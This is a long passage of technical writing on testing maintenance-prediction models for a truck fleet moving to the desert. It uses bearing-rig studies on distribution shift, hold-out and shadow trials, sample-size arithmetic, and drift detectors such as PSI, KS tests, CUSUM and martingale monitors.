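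A better explanation is that the Etios didn't need a service. Its parts were well within their healthy range, and both services were preventive, meaning the owner chose the date and no part had worn past its limit. The model estimates wear, so if it predicted that the parts would last another 276 days, it may have been about right, and the owner had the oil changed early. The model did better on the other three preventive services, with a mean error of 21 days, but for two of those the car was already worn enough for the model to issue a warning. The Etios result is weak evidence that a new climate harmed the predictions, and even weaker evidence about deserts.

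Fine-tuning increased the Etios errors, which had been 133 and 137 days. Khemani and Qureshi think the extra training on trips that followed earlier services made the model more confident that the car was healthy. But for the six services where a part had worn past its limit, fine-tuning cut the mean error from 25.9 days to 12.2.

The model flagged all six of those services, with or without fine-tuning, but Khemani and Qureshi acknowledge that the test is partly circular. They identified the services by looking for jumps in brake thickness, tyre tread and oil condition, and they gave the model the same three quantities as inputs. A formula calculates these quantities by adding up the estimated wear from each trip and resetting at a service, so they are not direct measurements. For the two Indian cars, the owners' service records at least confirm what work was done and when. The field results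 cover only the 30 days before each service, so they give no false-alarm rate for the months when a car needed no work.

### Bearings at speeds and loads the model has not seen

Test rigs give clearer numbers. Researchers run a bearing with a known fault at several fixed speeds or loads, train a model on all but one of these conditions, and test it on the one left out. Many use the same public datasets, so their models can be compared.

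*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on bearing speeds missing from its training data. The data came from Jiangnan University and were recorded at 600, 800 and 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The model averages the outputs of two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost, and a simpler linear one, logistic regression. It labels short stretches of vibration as normal or as one of three faults. When all three speeds appeared in both training and test data, an earlier version of the model was right 82.6% of the time. When one speed was left out of training, accuracy at that speed was 24.7% for 600 rpm, 27.1% for 800 and 40.6% for 1,000. About half of the test samples were normal, so labelling every sample "normal" would have been more accurate than the model at each of these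 speeds.

At 1,000 rpm, the model raised false alarms on 79% of the normal samples. In the terms used for the example fleet, its specificity was 21%.

The fall from 82.6% to 25% overstates the effect of the new speed. In the earlier test, neighbouring samples overlapped by half, and random assignment often put one in the training data and the other in the test data. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues also changed the order of two processing steps between the versions, and they warn that the comparison is not clean. Accuracy at familiar speeds was probably lower than 82.6%, but 25% at a new speed is still poor.

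Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained a model on ten bearing datasets. It passes vibration signals, frequency images and a description of the machine and its operating conditions through a language model with about 3 billion parameters. On a random split, its accuracy was 99.4%. When they left 26 operating conditions out of training one at a time, accuracy on the omitted conditions ranged from 54% to 100% and was above 80% in 17 of the 26 cases.

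Zou and colleagues find that the large drops occur mainly at the edge of the training range, especially at the highest speeds and loads. They think that high speeds cause resonances that never occur at lower speeds, so the model could not have learned them. This explanation makes sense. A desert would put many truck readings at or beyond the edge of the temperate range.

But their own results don't fit the explanation very well. In one dataset, accuracy was 88% at the lowest of the four speeds tested, which is also an edge, and 63% at the highest. The worst accuracy, 57%, was at one of the speeds in between. In the Jiangnan results, accuracy was also only 27% at 800 rpm, even though the training data included both a lower and a higher speed. A model trained on an operator's records from cool roads and very hot ones may therefore not work at every temperature between them.

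Zou and colleagues also used the Jiangnan data, and their model scored between 67% and 87% at the three left-out speeds, where the smaller model scored between 25% and 41%. The smaller model did not receive the speed as an input and worked from 20-millisecond samples, in which the shaft makes at most about a third of a turn. Zou and colleagues' model had information about the speed and had learned from nine other datasets. The same shift can therefore reduce one model's accuracy far more than another's, so a figure for the accuracy lost to a change of speed means little unless the model is specified.

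No single type of model was the most accurate in every test. At 800 rpm, the logistic regression was right 71% of the time and the random forest 25%. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that the forest had learned cut-off values that suited only the training speeds. A decision tree trained on cool engines could fail on a hot one for the same reason. In one test on another dataset, where the load changed instead of the speed, the forest scored 100% and the logistic regression 69%.

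### A different machine

Diagnostic accuracy usually falls more when the machine is replaced than when its operating conditions change. Zou and colleagues held out each of their ten datasets in turn, so the model was tested on bearings, sensors and rigs absent from its training data. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 63% and was below 50% in nine of the ten tests. Guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%.

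The model was better at telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, with 63% to 91% accuracy on the new machines. This is encouraging for an operator who only needs to know which trucks to inspect. However, these figures can be misleading if the dataset has few healthy bearings, because a model that classified every bearing as faulty would also score well.

A model can perform poorly on a new part even when it appears identical to the parts used in training. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) uses a Paderborn University dataset in which researchers recorded each bearing under four operating conditions. Some scores fell to around 0.5 when the test bearings were not among those used in training. Recording the same bearings under more conditions did not make up for having so few of them.

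Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, found the same problem in equipment other than bearings. They used sound recordings to rate the wear of an electromechanical axis on a five-step scale from new to nearly failed. For an axis not in the training data, every type of model they tried did little better than guessing. Of the rig tests described here, this one comes closest to estimating remaining life.

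This matters for the example fleet if the operator buys desert versions of its trucks, or sends older trucks and keeps the newer ones at home. Both the machines and the climate would then be new to the model, and if accuracy fell, the operator could not tell which of the two had caused it.

| What was new in the test | Study | Accuracy with random split | Accuracy on what was new |
|---|---|---|---|
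| Motor load, four cases | Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues | – | 92–100% |
| Shaft speed, three cases | Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues | 82.6% (earlier version) | 25–41% |
| Speed or load, 26 cases | Zou and colleagues | 99.4% | 54–100% |
| Whole machine, ten cases | Zou and colleagues | 99.4% | 20–63% |

### Shifts that did little harm

The first row of the table comes from a dataset recorded at Case Western Reserve University under four motor loads. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues left each load out of the training data in turn, and their combined model was right every time for three of them and 92% of the time for the fourth. The random forest alone made no errors at any load. One likely reason for this high accuracy is that the shaft speed varied by only about 4% between the loads, so the vibration frequencies hardly changed.

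Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, compared the effects of load and speed changes on fault diagnosis in a gearbox. When the load switched between 20 and 15 newton-metres during a run, their model diagnosed the faults with 100% accuracy. When the speed switched between 2,000 and 1,500 rpm, the same design was 80% accurate for a broken tooth. Replacing its final stage with a simpler classifier raised this to 95%. Han and colleagues explain that load mostly changes the strength of the vibration, whereas speed changes its frequencies, which can hide the signs of a fault. The training data included both steady speeds and both steady loads, so only the transitions were new, which makes this an easier test than leaving out a whole condition.

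A hydraulic system gives an example closer to the desert case. Goodarzi and colleagues trained models to judge the state of a valve from a pressure signal, then tested them with the system's cooler at a performance level (3%, 20% or 100%) missing from the training data. The best model was still right 97% of the time. It used only four features, which came largely from the moment when the valve switches. The cooler level affected these features, splitting the readings for each valve state into three separate clusters, but the clusters for different valve states did not overlap. This was data drift without model drift, and an alarm that monitored only the inputs would probably have raised a false alarm.

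On the same hydraulic data, the worst combination of features and classifier scored about 60 percentage points below the best. Goodarzi and colleagues tried 70 combinations, and the 97% is the best score among them. An operator who picked a method by its random-split score might not have picked the one that achieved it. The researchers also caution that these datasets were not designed to study shift, so it is unclear how large each shift was.

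*When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) points out that splitting the Case Western data by load tests a change in operating conditions, not new bearings. A perfect score after a load change therefore shows only that the model can still identify faults in bearings it was trained on. An operator who moves the same trucks to the desert has a similar advantage at first, but loses it as the trucks wear and workshops replace their parts.

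### From a test rig to a desert truck

None of these experiments moved vehicles from temperate roads to a desert and counted the failures in both places, so their percentages should not be applied to trucks. They do show that a high score under familiar conditions does not rule out a large loss elsewhere, since a model that scores 99.4% on a random split can score 54% at a new load. However, some large changes in conditions did no harm.

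The loss in a working fleet may differ from the loss on a test rig, partly because rigs test diagnosis. The fault is already there, often because someone cut it into the metal, and the model only has to identify it. The example fleet's model has to flag a truck up to 30 days before it fails, when the symptoms may be faint and a change in temperature could hide them more easily. That would make the fleet's loss larger than the rig's. But going from 600 to 1,000 rpm greatly changes a vibration signal, and hot weather may change a truck's average readings over a month much less, which would make the fleet's loss smaller. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

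The rig tests also leave out many effects of desert conditions. Researchers set the number of faulty bearings, so the tests don't reproduce the rise in failures that occurs when, for example, rough ground breaks more suspensions. The recordings are also too short for dust to wear out an engine whose readings look normal. The compressor experiment has similar limits because its engineers introduced the same faults in both seasons. These tests mostly measure how changed readings affect the model, so a model could pass all of them and still miss the extra failures caused by dust.

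The share of a model's alarms that are correct also depends on how many machines are faulty. Specificity in the 1,000 rpm test was 21%. If a model with that specificity caught every fault, which is a generous assumption, 56% of its alarms would be correct on a rig where half the samples are faulty. In the example fleet's desert month, with 80 failing trucks and 920 healthy ones (invented figures), the same model would raise 727 false alarms, and about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

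## Testing the model before the vehicles move

In published tests, models lost anywhere from none to almost all of their accuracy under new conditions, so an operator has to test its own model. The easiest checks need only records the operator already has, and should come before any trial in the desert.

### Writing down the operating conditions

The operator begins by listing the conditions in which the model must work. Engineers call this list the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes it as the boundaries within which a system must work properly, and accepts that nobody can list every situation inside them. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), the developers built their list from scenarios that domain experts supplied. For trucks, the experts would be drivers and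 mechanics who have worked in a desert, because a data analyst may not know how often crews there clean an air filter.

The operator then compares the list with the training records and marks the gaps.

| Condition (example fleet, all invented) | Training records | Expected in the desert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | −10 to 36°C, rarely above 30 | 5 to 48°C | Nothing above 36°C, little above 30 |
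| Dust | Not recorded | Heavy in convoys | Unknown |
| Load | Mostly half full | Mostly full | Few full loads |
| Terrain | 95% paved | 40% paved | Few off-road trips |
| Vehicle variant | Standard air intake | Intake with pre-cleaner | New part |
| Servicing | Filter checked monthly | Filter checked daily | New practice |

A model learns about failure from trucks that failed, so counting readings makes the records look more complete than they are. Suppose the fleet has two years of records, covering 24,000 truck-months (a truck-month is one truck in use for 30 days) and 480 failures. If 2% of those truck-months averaged above 30°C, the hot truck-months would include about 10 failures. If a tenth of the hot truck-months also had full loads, the records would include about one failure of a hot, fully loaded truck, even though heat and full loads each appear in the data.

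A gap shows where the model's accuracy is unknown, and it is sensible to assume the model will be inaccurate there until someone has tested it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, states that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in those conditions. That claim is too strong, because some of the rig models worked well at loads missing from their training data.

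The list is more useful when turned into limits that a computer can check. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) sets upper and lower limits on 14 flight parameters, such as speed and altitude. It allows tighter limits where data are thin or the model does badly, and the software marks any estimate made outside the limits as invalid.

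This works only for what a sensor measures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the limits engineers set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the model's data. Dust, for example, belongs on the written list even if no sensor records it, and someone who knows the route has to judge whether a truck is within the limit.

### Holding out whole environments

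The operator can use old records to test how the model performs in an environment it was not trained on. The operator groups the records by environment, for example by depot and season, then trains the model on all but one group and tests it on the group left out. This is repeated for each group, as the bearing researchers did with speeds and loads.

*An Efficient Machine Learning Approach for Degradation Forecasting in AEM Water Electrolysis* (2026) uses this method because each of its 12 experimental runs yields many overlapping samples, and a random split would inflate the score. Truck records need the same precaution because a truck's readings are similar from one day to the next.

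The operator should hold out trucks as well as environments, because test results can be misleading if the same trucks appear in both the training and test records. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* reports an experiment that kept the trained models fixed and changed only the test recordings. With raw vibration signals as input, the average AUC was 0.99 on repeat recordings of the training bearings, 0.87 on the same bearings under a new operating condition, and 0.54 on new bearings, which is close to guessing. The operator should also use only the training records to calculate any averages for rescaling the readings, since including the test records leaks information about them.

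An average score over all environments can hide important failures. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) forecasts the percentage of customers who lose power in bad weather. When each of 13 US states was held out in turn, the average error was 6.1 percentage points, barely above the 6 points from a random split. Yet in several states the model did worse than predicting the state's average. When whole weather events were held out, the model consistently beat the average only for hurricanes. These averages are hard to beat because they came from the test data, which a forecaster would not have beforehand. Still, a truck operator should look at the worst depot and the worst season as well as the average score.

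The choice of which environment to hold out also matters. *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning* (2024) trains turbofan models on short flights and tests them on medium and long ones. An operator sending vehicles to the desert should likewise hold out the records from its hottest and dustiest depots, since conditions there are the closest it has to those at the destination. After the test, it should train the final model on all the records, including those it held out.

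Even a careful hold-out test can miss the difference that matters. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft and used it to estimate the remaining life of three others. Their baseline model's average error was 128 flight hours for a compressor in the same position on a different aircraft, 1,530 hours for one in a different position on the same aircraft, and 1,952 hours for one that differed in both. The two compressors with large errors also lasted much longer than the training pair. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the problem to this difference in lifespan, which nobody could have listed as a gap in advance. Each test used only one compressor, so it is also hard to separate the effect of position from chance.

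A model that fails at the hottest temperate depot will probably fail in the desert too. Success there is weaker evidence about the desert, because a model that works at 34°C may still fail at 48°C.

### Simulated and laboratory data

Simulation can supply examples of failures that the records lack. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a literature review, describes a project that simulated a gearbox to produce labelled examples of faults because real ones were scarce. A truck operator could similarly simulate a hot engine with a clogged filter.

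Simulated faults may not look like real ones. *FactoryNet* (2026) compares simulated robot arms with real ones. A model trained on the simulation learned a fair amount about which stage of a task the robot was in, but before calibration the simulator gave no detectable fault signal on either real robot. After the researchers adjusted the simulator to reproduce the real motor current, the model could detect one fault, an extra payload. So an operator needs real measurements of a fault before trusting the simulated version, and may have none for desert faults.

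Simulated tests can also be too easy. *FactoryNet* generated 37,500 episodes with faults and discarded 5,138 because the fault left no measurable trace. It acknowledges that this biases the set towards detectable faults. If a model caught the fault in 80% of the remaining episodes and in none of the discarded ones, its sensitivity across all 37,500 would be 69%.

Adding simulated examples to the training data carries a similar risk. In *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accuracy on bearing faults was 90.7% when 70% of the fault examples were real and 81.7% when only 10% were. With few real examples, the model labelled many faulty bearings as normal, which is the more expensive mistake for a truck fleet. In *RealPDEBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, training on real measurements instead of simulations cut the error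 by between 9% and 79%, even when the simulations used the same physical parameters.

A simpler use of simulation is to alter real temperate records as the desert might. The operator could lower every airflow signal by 12%, the drop that dust caused in the Warsaw bench tests, and count how many trucks the model then flags. Lu, Cvijic and Balasuriya did something similar in *Challenges and Progress in Predictive Maintenance of Long-Endurance & Long-Range Uncrewed Platforms*, using a simulated suspension failure on a military vehicle. Adding noise to the signal raised the average error from 6.1 to 13.1 minutes for forecasts up to 100 minutes ahead. The operator can learn from such a test which sensors the model depends on, but not whether the trucks' real risk has changed.

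Laboratory tests use real parts, though the damage may be artificial. *Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes how the Paderborn researchers made some bearing faults by drilling, engraving and electrical machining, and others by running bearings in accelerated life tests. The second method is closer to ordinary wear. An operator with access to a hot chamber can quickly check how heat changes a healthy engine's readings, but reproducing months of dust wear is much harder.

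### A trial without acting on the alarms

The last step before the main move is a test often called shadow running, in which the operator runs the model on a few trucks sent ahead, or on data borrowed from trucks already in the desert. The operator doesn't tell the mechanics which trucks the model flags, because if they replaced a part in response, nobody would know whether the part would have failed. The operator stores each prediction with its date, services the trucks on the usual schedule, and checks after 30 days which ones failed.

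Some trucks will break down if their alarms are ignored. The operator can keep the trial trucks near a workshop and still inspect them when an alarm points to a fault that could injure someone, such as failing brakes. It should record those inspections separately, since a worn part found early is not quite the same outcome as a breakdown.

Much of what a trial reveals has little to do with failures. For example, it may show that a connector full of sand is causing gaps in the data, or that half the readings fall outside the training range. The National Academies also expect operational testing to expose environmental effects that degrade a model.

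A rise in false alarms also shows up fairly quickly. Twenty trucks running for three months give 60 truck-months, and at the example fleet's invented desert base rate of 8%, about 55 of these end without a failure. In those 55, the model raises about 3 false alarms if specificity is still 95% and about 11 if it has fallen to 80%, a difference large enough to notice.

The trial can give misleading results if its trucks are newer than the rest of the fleet, if the best mechanics maintain them, or if the trial takes place in the cool season. A three-month trial also ends before dust has done most of its damage.

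### How many failures a trial needs

Missed failures are much harder to measure, because only about 5 trucks in the same trial would fail. If the model flagged 4 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to 99%. A model whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would still have about a 19% chance of flagging at least 4 of the 5.

The number of failures needed to estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is roughly

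n = 1.96² · s(1 − s) / d².

With s = 0.8 and d = 0.1, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01 = 61.5, which rounds up to 62 failures. Dividing 62 by the base rate gives the number of truck-months in which that many failures are expected.

| What the operator wants to know | Failures | Truck-months at 8% | Truck-months at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity near 80%, to within 10 points | 62 | 775 | 3,100 |
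| Sensitivity near 80%, to within 5 points | 246 | 3,075 | 12,300 |
| Whether sensitivity is above 50% | 18 | 225 | 900 |

At the desert rate, 775 truck-months means about 65 trucks for a year. The last row covers an easier question. If the operator requires the model to flag at least 13 of 18 failing trucks, a model with 50% sensitivity passes about 5% of the time and one with 80% about 87% of the time. This test could be realistic with 40 trucks over six months.

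Valot and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the helicopter model, requiring a 99% probability that its true score lies within 5% of the test score. For a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is 4 percentage points, and meeting it requires about 664 failures. This is reasonable for a model that estimates weight at every takeoff, but impractical for one that predicts rare breakdowns.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that failures are independent. If one dust storm disables six trucks, those six failures provide less information than six separate ones, so the operator needs data from more failures.

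A short trial therefore cannot replace monitoring after deployment. It leaves too much uncertainty about missed failures and covers only one season and the early stages of wear. The full fleet would have about 80 failures in its first 30 days, so if the workshops keep records, they would soon have the evidence that the trial could not provide.

### Deploy, add inspections, restrict or wait

Using the model in the desert exactly as at home is justified if the comparison found no important gaps, the worst held-out environment scored nearly as well as familiar ones, and the trial produced no surprises. The trial alone will rarely be enough. At the costs assumed for the example fleet, leaving an unflagged truck alone makes sense only if its risk of failure is below about 2%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150 unflagged truck-months without a failure. If the true risk were 1.8%,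 as in the example where only the base rate rises, the model would pass only about 7% of the time.

Deploying the model with extra inspections makes sense if it still picks out risky trucks but may miss many others. Passing the 13-out-of-18 test would be good evidence for this choice. Even in the example fleet's worst case, the model's errors cost about half the 40,000 units lost by letting all 80 trucks fail. The model is therefore worth using if the workshop cannot inspect every truck. The extra inspections should go to unflagged trucks in the marked gaps, such as those driving off-road with full loads.

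If the model did well in some held-out environments and badly in others, the operator can restrict it to the conditions where it worked. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for a system design that passes the model only inputs from its defined domain. For the example fleet, this might mean using the model only for trucks on paved roads below 36°C and servicing the others on a fixed schedule. This is useful only if someone can tell each day which trucks meet those conditions, and if enough trucks meet them.

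The operator should wait to use the model if it did little better than guessing in the hottest held-out depot, if it missed most of the failures in the trial, or if the fleet will have both a new climate and a new type of truck that no test has covered. The trucks can still go, with scheduled maintenance in place of the model's list. The operator can keep running the model on all 1,000 trucks without acting on its predictions. The full fleet would provide more failures to learn from in a month than 20 trial trucks would in four years, unless the scheduled servicing prevented many of them.

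## Watching the sensor data for change

The operator has to wait 30 days to learn which trucks failed, but new sensor readings arrive every day. Software can compare them with older readings and raise an alarm if the two sets differ. Banks compare new loan applicants with earlier ones for the same reason, since a borrower may take a year to default. One of the most popular measures of drift comes from credit scoring. These methods detect data drift. They can't show whether the predictions have got worse, but a large change is a good reason to check.

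### Choosing what to compare

The operator needs to compare new sensor data with two references, the training data and data collected during the first few weeks in the desert, after someone has checked that the sensors work. With the training data alone, every temperature sensor in the example fleet would probably trigger an alarm on the first day in the desert, and the alarms would stay on for the whole deployment. They would confirm that the trucks had left familiar conditions, but the operator couldn't use them to detect anything that happened later, such as sand getting into a connector in week six.

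Both references should stay fixed. If the operator compared each week with the one before, a coolant temperature that rose by half a degree a week would never look unusual, even after it had risen 10 degrees in 20 weeks. A reference that keeps growing has a similar weakness. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that readings taken after a change enter the reference and make later readings look less unusual.

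The comparison window is the period of new data. A shorter window gives an earlier warning but contains fewer readings, so chance differences are larger. The window should cover whole days, because desert nights are much colder than the afternoons. Using one value per truck per day, such as the average, is also safer, because a thousand readings from one truck in one afternoon are nearly identical.

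Next, the operator should compare similar trucks. Suppose heavy trucks run at 95°C and light ones at 85°C (invented figures). If the share of heavy trucks rises from 30% to 60%, the fleet average rises from 88°C to 91°C even though no truck is running hotter. The Scania data that Dimidov and colleagues used list eight specifications for each truck. Grouping by all eight would create too many groups (6,561 with only three options for each), so the operator should use two or three. Khemani and Qureshi say that mileage, geography and driving style also affect how a vehicle wears.

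Comparing a truck with its group also helps to explain an alarm. If only that truck's readings change, it probably has a fault. If the whole group's readings change overnight, the cause is more likely to be the weather or a software update. Dimidov and colleagues note that software updates can alter the recorded values, so the operator should log each update.

Seasonal changes are harder to handle. A fleet that arrives in January may find desert air no warmer than a summer at home, so the monitor raises no alarm until May, when normal spring warming triggers one. The usual remedy is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but this isn't possible in the first year. The operator can instead compare trucks at similar air temperatures, for example by tracking how much hotter the coolant is than the air. This removes most of the weather's effect and leaves changes in the cooling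 system. It also hides the rise in coolant temperature itself, which may matter to the model, so the operator should track that temperature as well.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of readings that fall into each of several bands. If band j had share qⱼ in the reference and has share pⱼ now,

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Here is the calculation for coolant temperature in three bands.

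| Coolant temperature (invented) | Reference share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 10% | 0.220 |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| High | 10% | 40% | 0.416 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.654 |

The result, about 0.65, is well above the customary alarm level of 0.25. That level is a rule of thumb from credit scoring, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Values below 0.1 count as no substantial change, and values of 0.25 or more count as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the alarm level at 0.2 instead. None of these thresholds is based on the cost of a breakdown or a measured loss of accuracy.

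PSI also depends on the number of readings and bands, which a fixed alarm level doesn't account for. If nothing has changed, two samples of n and m readings in k bands have an average PSI of about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For three bands and 1,000 trucks in each sample, this is 0.004, so a PSI of 0.65 is far too large to be chance. For ten bands and 50 new readings against a very large reference, the average is 0.18, so an alarm set at 0.2 will often go off when nothing has changed.

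Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often this happens. He drew daily batches at random from a census dataset with 14 features, so there was no real drift, and ran several detectors for 30 days. Averaged over five runs, the PSI with ten bands and an alarm level of 0.2 raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows, on 29 days with 100 rows and on 1.6 days with 200. A group of 50 similar trucks that each supply one value per day would produce a batch of 50, the size with the most false alarms. Using fewer bands reduces false alarms. The operator can also follow du Pisanie and colleagues by simulating many samples from the reference shares and setting the alarm at a value that chance rarely exceeds.

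The PSI misses any change inside a band. With Scania's temperature bands, for example, a move from 25 to 45 degrees leaves the index at zero. It also ignores the order of the bands, and it becomes infinite if a band is empty in one sample and not in the other. Its great advantage is that it takes very little computation, because it needs only counts. Scania's control units already store some readings as counts.

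### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples without grouping readings into bands. For every temperature, it calculates the share of readings in each sample at or below that temperature. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares. In the coolant example, 90% of the reference readings are at or below the top of the middle band, compared with 60% of the new ones, so D is at least 0.30.

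Whether that counts as a change depends on the sample size. At the 5% error level, the test raises an alarm if D exceeds roughly 1.36·√(1/n + 1/m). This threshold is 0.06 with 1,000 trucks in each sample and 0.35 with 30, so a difference of 0.30 would be obvious in the whole fleet but could go unnoticed in a small group.

With very large samples, a statistical test can flag differences too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank compares two groups of 100,000 customers, and the share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but nobody would rebuild a model over it. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each sending one reading a minute, produces 1.44 million readings a day. With two such days to compare, the test would flag a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. It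 would also greatly overstate the evidence, because it treats every reading as independent.

An operator should therefore ask how large a change is as well as whether it is real. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. For the coolant readings, this is 10% + 50% + 10% = 70%. A workshop manager can understand this figure without knowing any statistics.

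The KS test handles one sensor at a time and is insensitive to changes at the extremes. If 1% of the trucks went from 95°C to 115°C, D would rise by only 0.01, although those trucks might be the ones about to fail. The test takes little computation but needs the individual readings, which an operator who has only histograms doesn't have.

### A classifier that separates old data from new

The third method turns the comparison into a prediction task. The operator labels the reference readings "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on trucks left out of training. If the two sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the AUC will be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means that the readings have changed.

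A classifier trained to distinguish home data from desert data can reveal changes in how sensors relate to each other. Suppose the coolant ran hot only under heavy loads at home, but also runs hot under light loads in the desert. If the temperatures and the loads each kept the same distribution, as they might, the PSI and the KS test would not detect the change. A classifier that receives both readings can detect the new combination if it is flexible enough. A plain logistic regression would miss it because it adds up a separate contribution from each sensor.

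Singh used a logistic regression, with an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. It raised false alarms on 3 of the 30 days with 50 rows and on 0.4 of the 30 with 200 rows. But even under the larger shifts, it caught the drift on at most 46% of days, while the KS test caught it on up to 90%. The setup favours the KS test because Singh shifted only one feature, people's age, and left the relationships between features unchanged.

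A bigger danger with trucks is that the classifier can separate old data from new for a trivial reason. An odometer reading only goes up, so a truck's new readings are always higher than its old ones, and the AUC will be high even if nothing of interest has changed. The operator has to convert running counters like this one to rates, such as kilometres per day, and remove dates and software versions. Training a new classifier for each comparison also takes more computing and skill than the other two methods, and someone then has to work out which sensors account for the difference.

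### Adding up evidence day by day

All three methods judge each window separately, so a small change that persists for weeks may never trigger them. A sequential method carries evidence forward. The oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let z be the day's average coolant temperature, measured in standard deviations above its reference value. The running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds 5. On ordinary days, z − 0.5 is usually negative and the total stays near zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches the alarm level after about 10 days. A rule that waited for a single day above 3 standard deviations would take 44 days on average to catch the same change. The two rules have similar false-alarm rates, about one in 930 days for the CUSUM and one in 740 for the single-day rule, if the daily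 values are independent and follow a normal distribution. Real temperatures aren't independent from day to day, since a heatwave lasts a week, so the true rate would be higher.

This CUSUM catches only rises in the average. It needs a second total to catch falls, and it can miss a change in which half the trucks run hotter and half cooler. It takes as little computation as the PSI. The Page–Hinkley test, which many researchers use, works in much the same way. Wang et al. (2025), in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, describe it as adding up departures from the running average, less a permitted difference, until the total passes a threshold.

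A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, whereas a martingale test limits the chance of ever raising one. A martingale is a sequence of values that on average neither rises nor falls from one step to the next. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, built one from a neural network that classifies data as old or new. The score starts at 1, and their formula multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct answer and 0.54 after each wrong one. Without drift, the network is right half the time, so the expected score stays at 1. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely over the whole deployment.

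Even if the network is right every time, it takes at least 13 answers for the score to pass 100. Hindy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi down a runway. The alarm came after an average of 14.9 taxi runs when they added noise to the images and 21.7 when they moved the aircraft to a new airport. An older martingale method took 38.1 and 62.8 runs. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a shift.

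The formula has two weaknesses that matter for a truck fleet. First, if the network is right less than about 62% of the time after a shift, the wrong answers outweigh the right ones and the score tends to shrink, so the test will probably miss a mild shift however long it lasts. Second, long periods without drift delay detection. The expected score stays at 1 during them, but the typical score falls by about 11% at each step, so after 100 steps the network would need about 44 correct answers in a row to raise the alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports a similar effect in another martingale monitor, whose median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero.

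Hindy and colleagues monitor both the camera images and the system's outputs to distinguish between causes of change. A grainy camera changes the images but not the aircraft's true path, while a new airport changes both. This method would be less reliable on a truck, where dust on the air-flow meter may change the model's risk estimates as well as the sensor readings.

### False alarms from many checks

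Suppose the operator runs 100 independent checks a day, one for each combination of sensor and truck group, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The checks will produce an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 false alarm a day, and 63% of days will have at least one. After a month, few people will still be investigating the alarms.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of checks. At 0.01% per check, the fleet has one false alarm every 100 days on average, but real changes become harder to detect. A one-sided check catches a rise of three standard errors 75% of the time at a 1% error rate, but only 24% of the time at 0.01%. In practice, the checks are also not independent. One hot afternoon can set off 20 temperature alarms together, so false alarms arrive in bursts even though their average number stays the same.

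Singh reports that the correction cut false alarms substantially but reduced detection somewhat, yet his tables give the same counts with and without it at every batch size. His KS test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30, whereas 14 independent tests at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about half of all days. His paper is more useful for its results on the PSI with small batches than as evidence on the correction.

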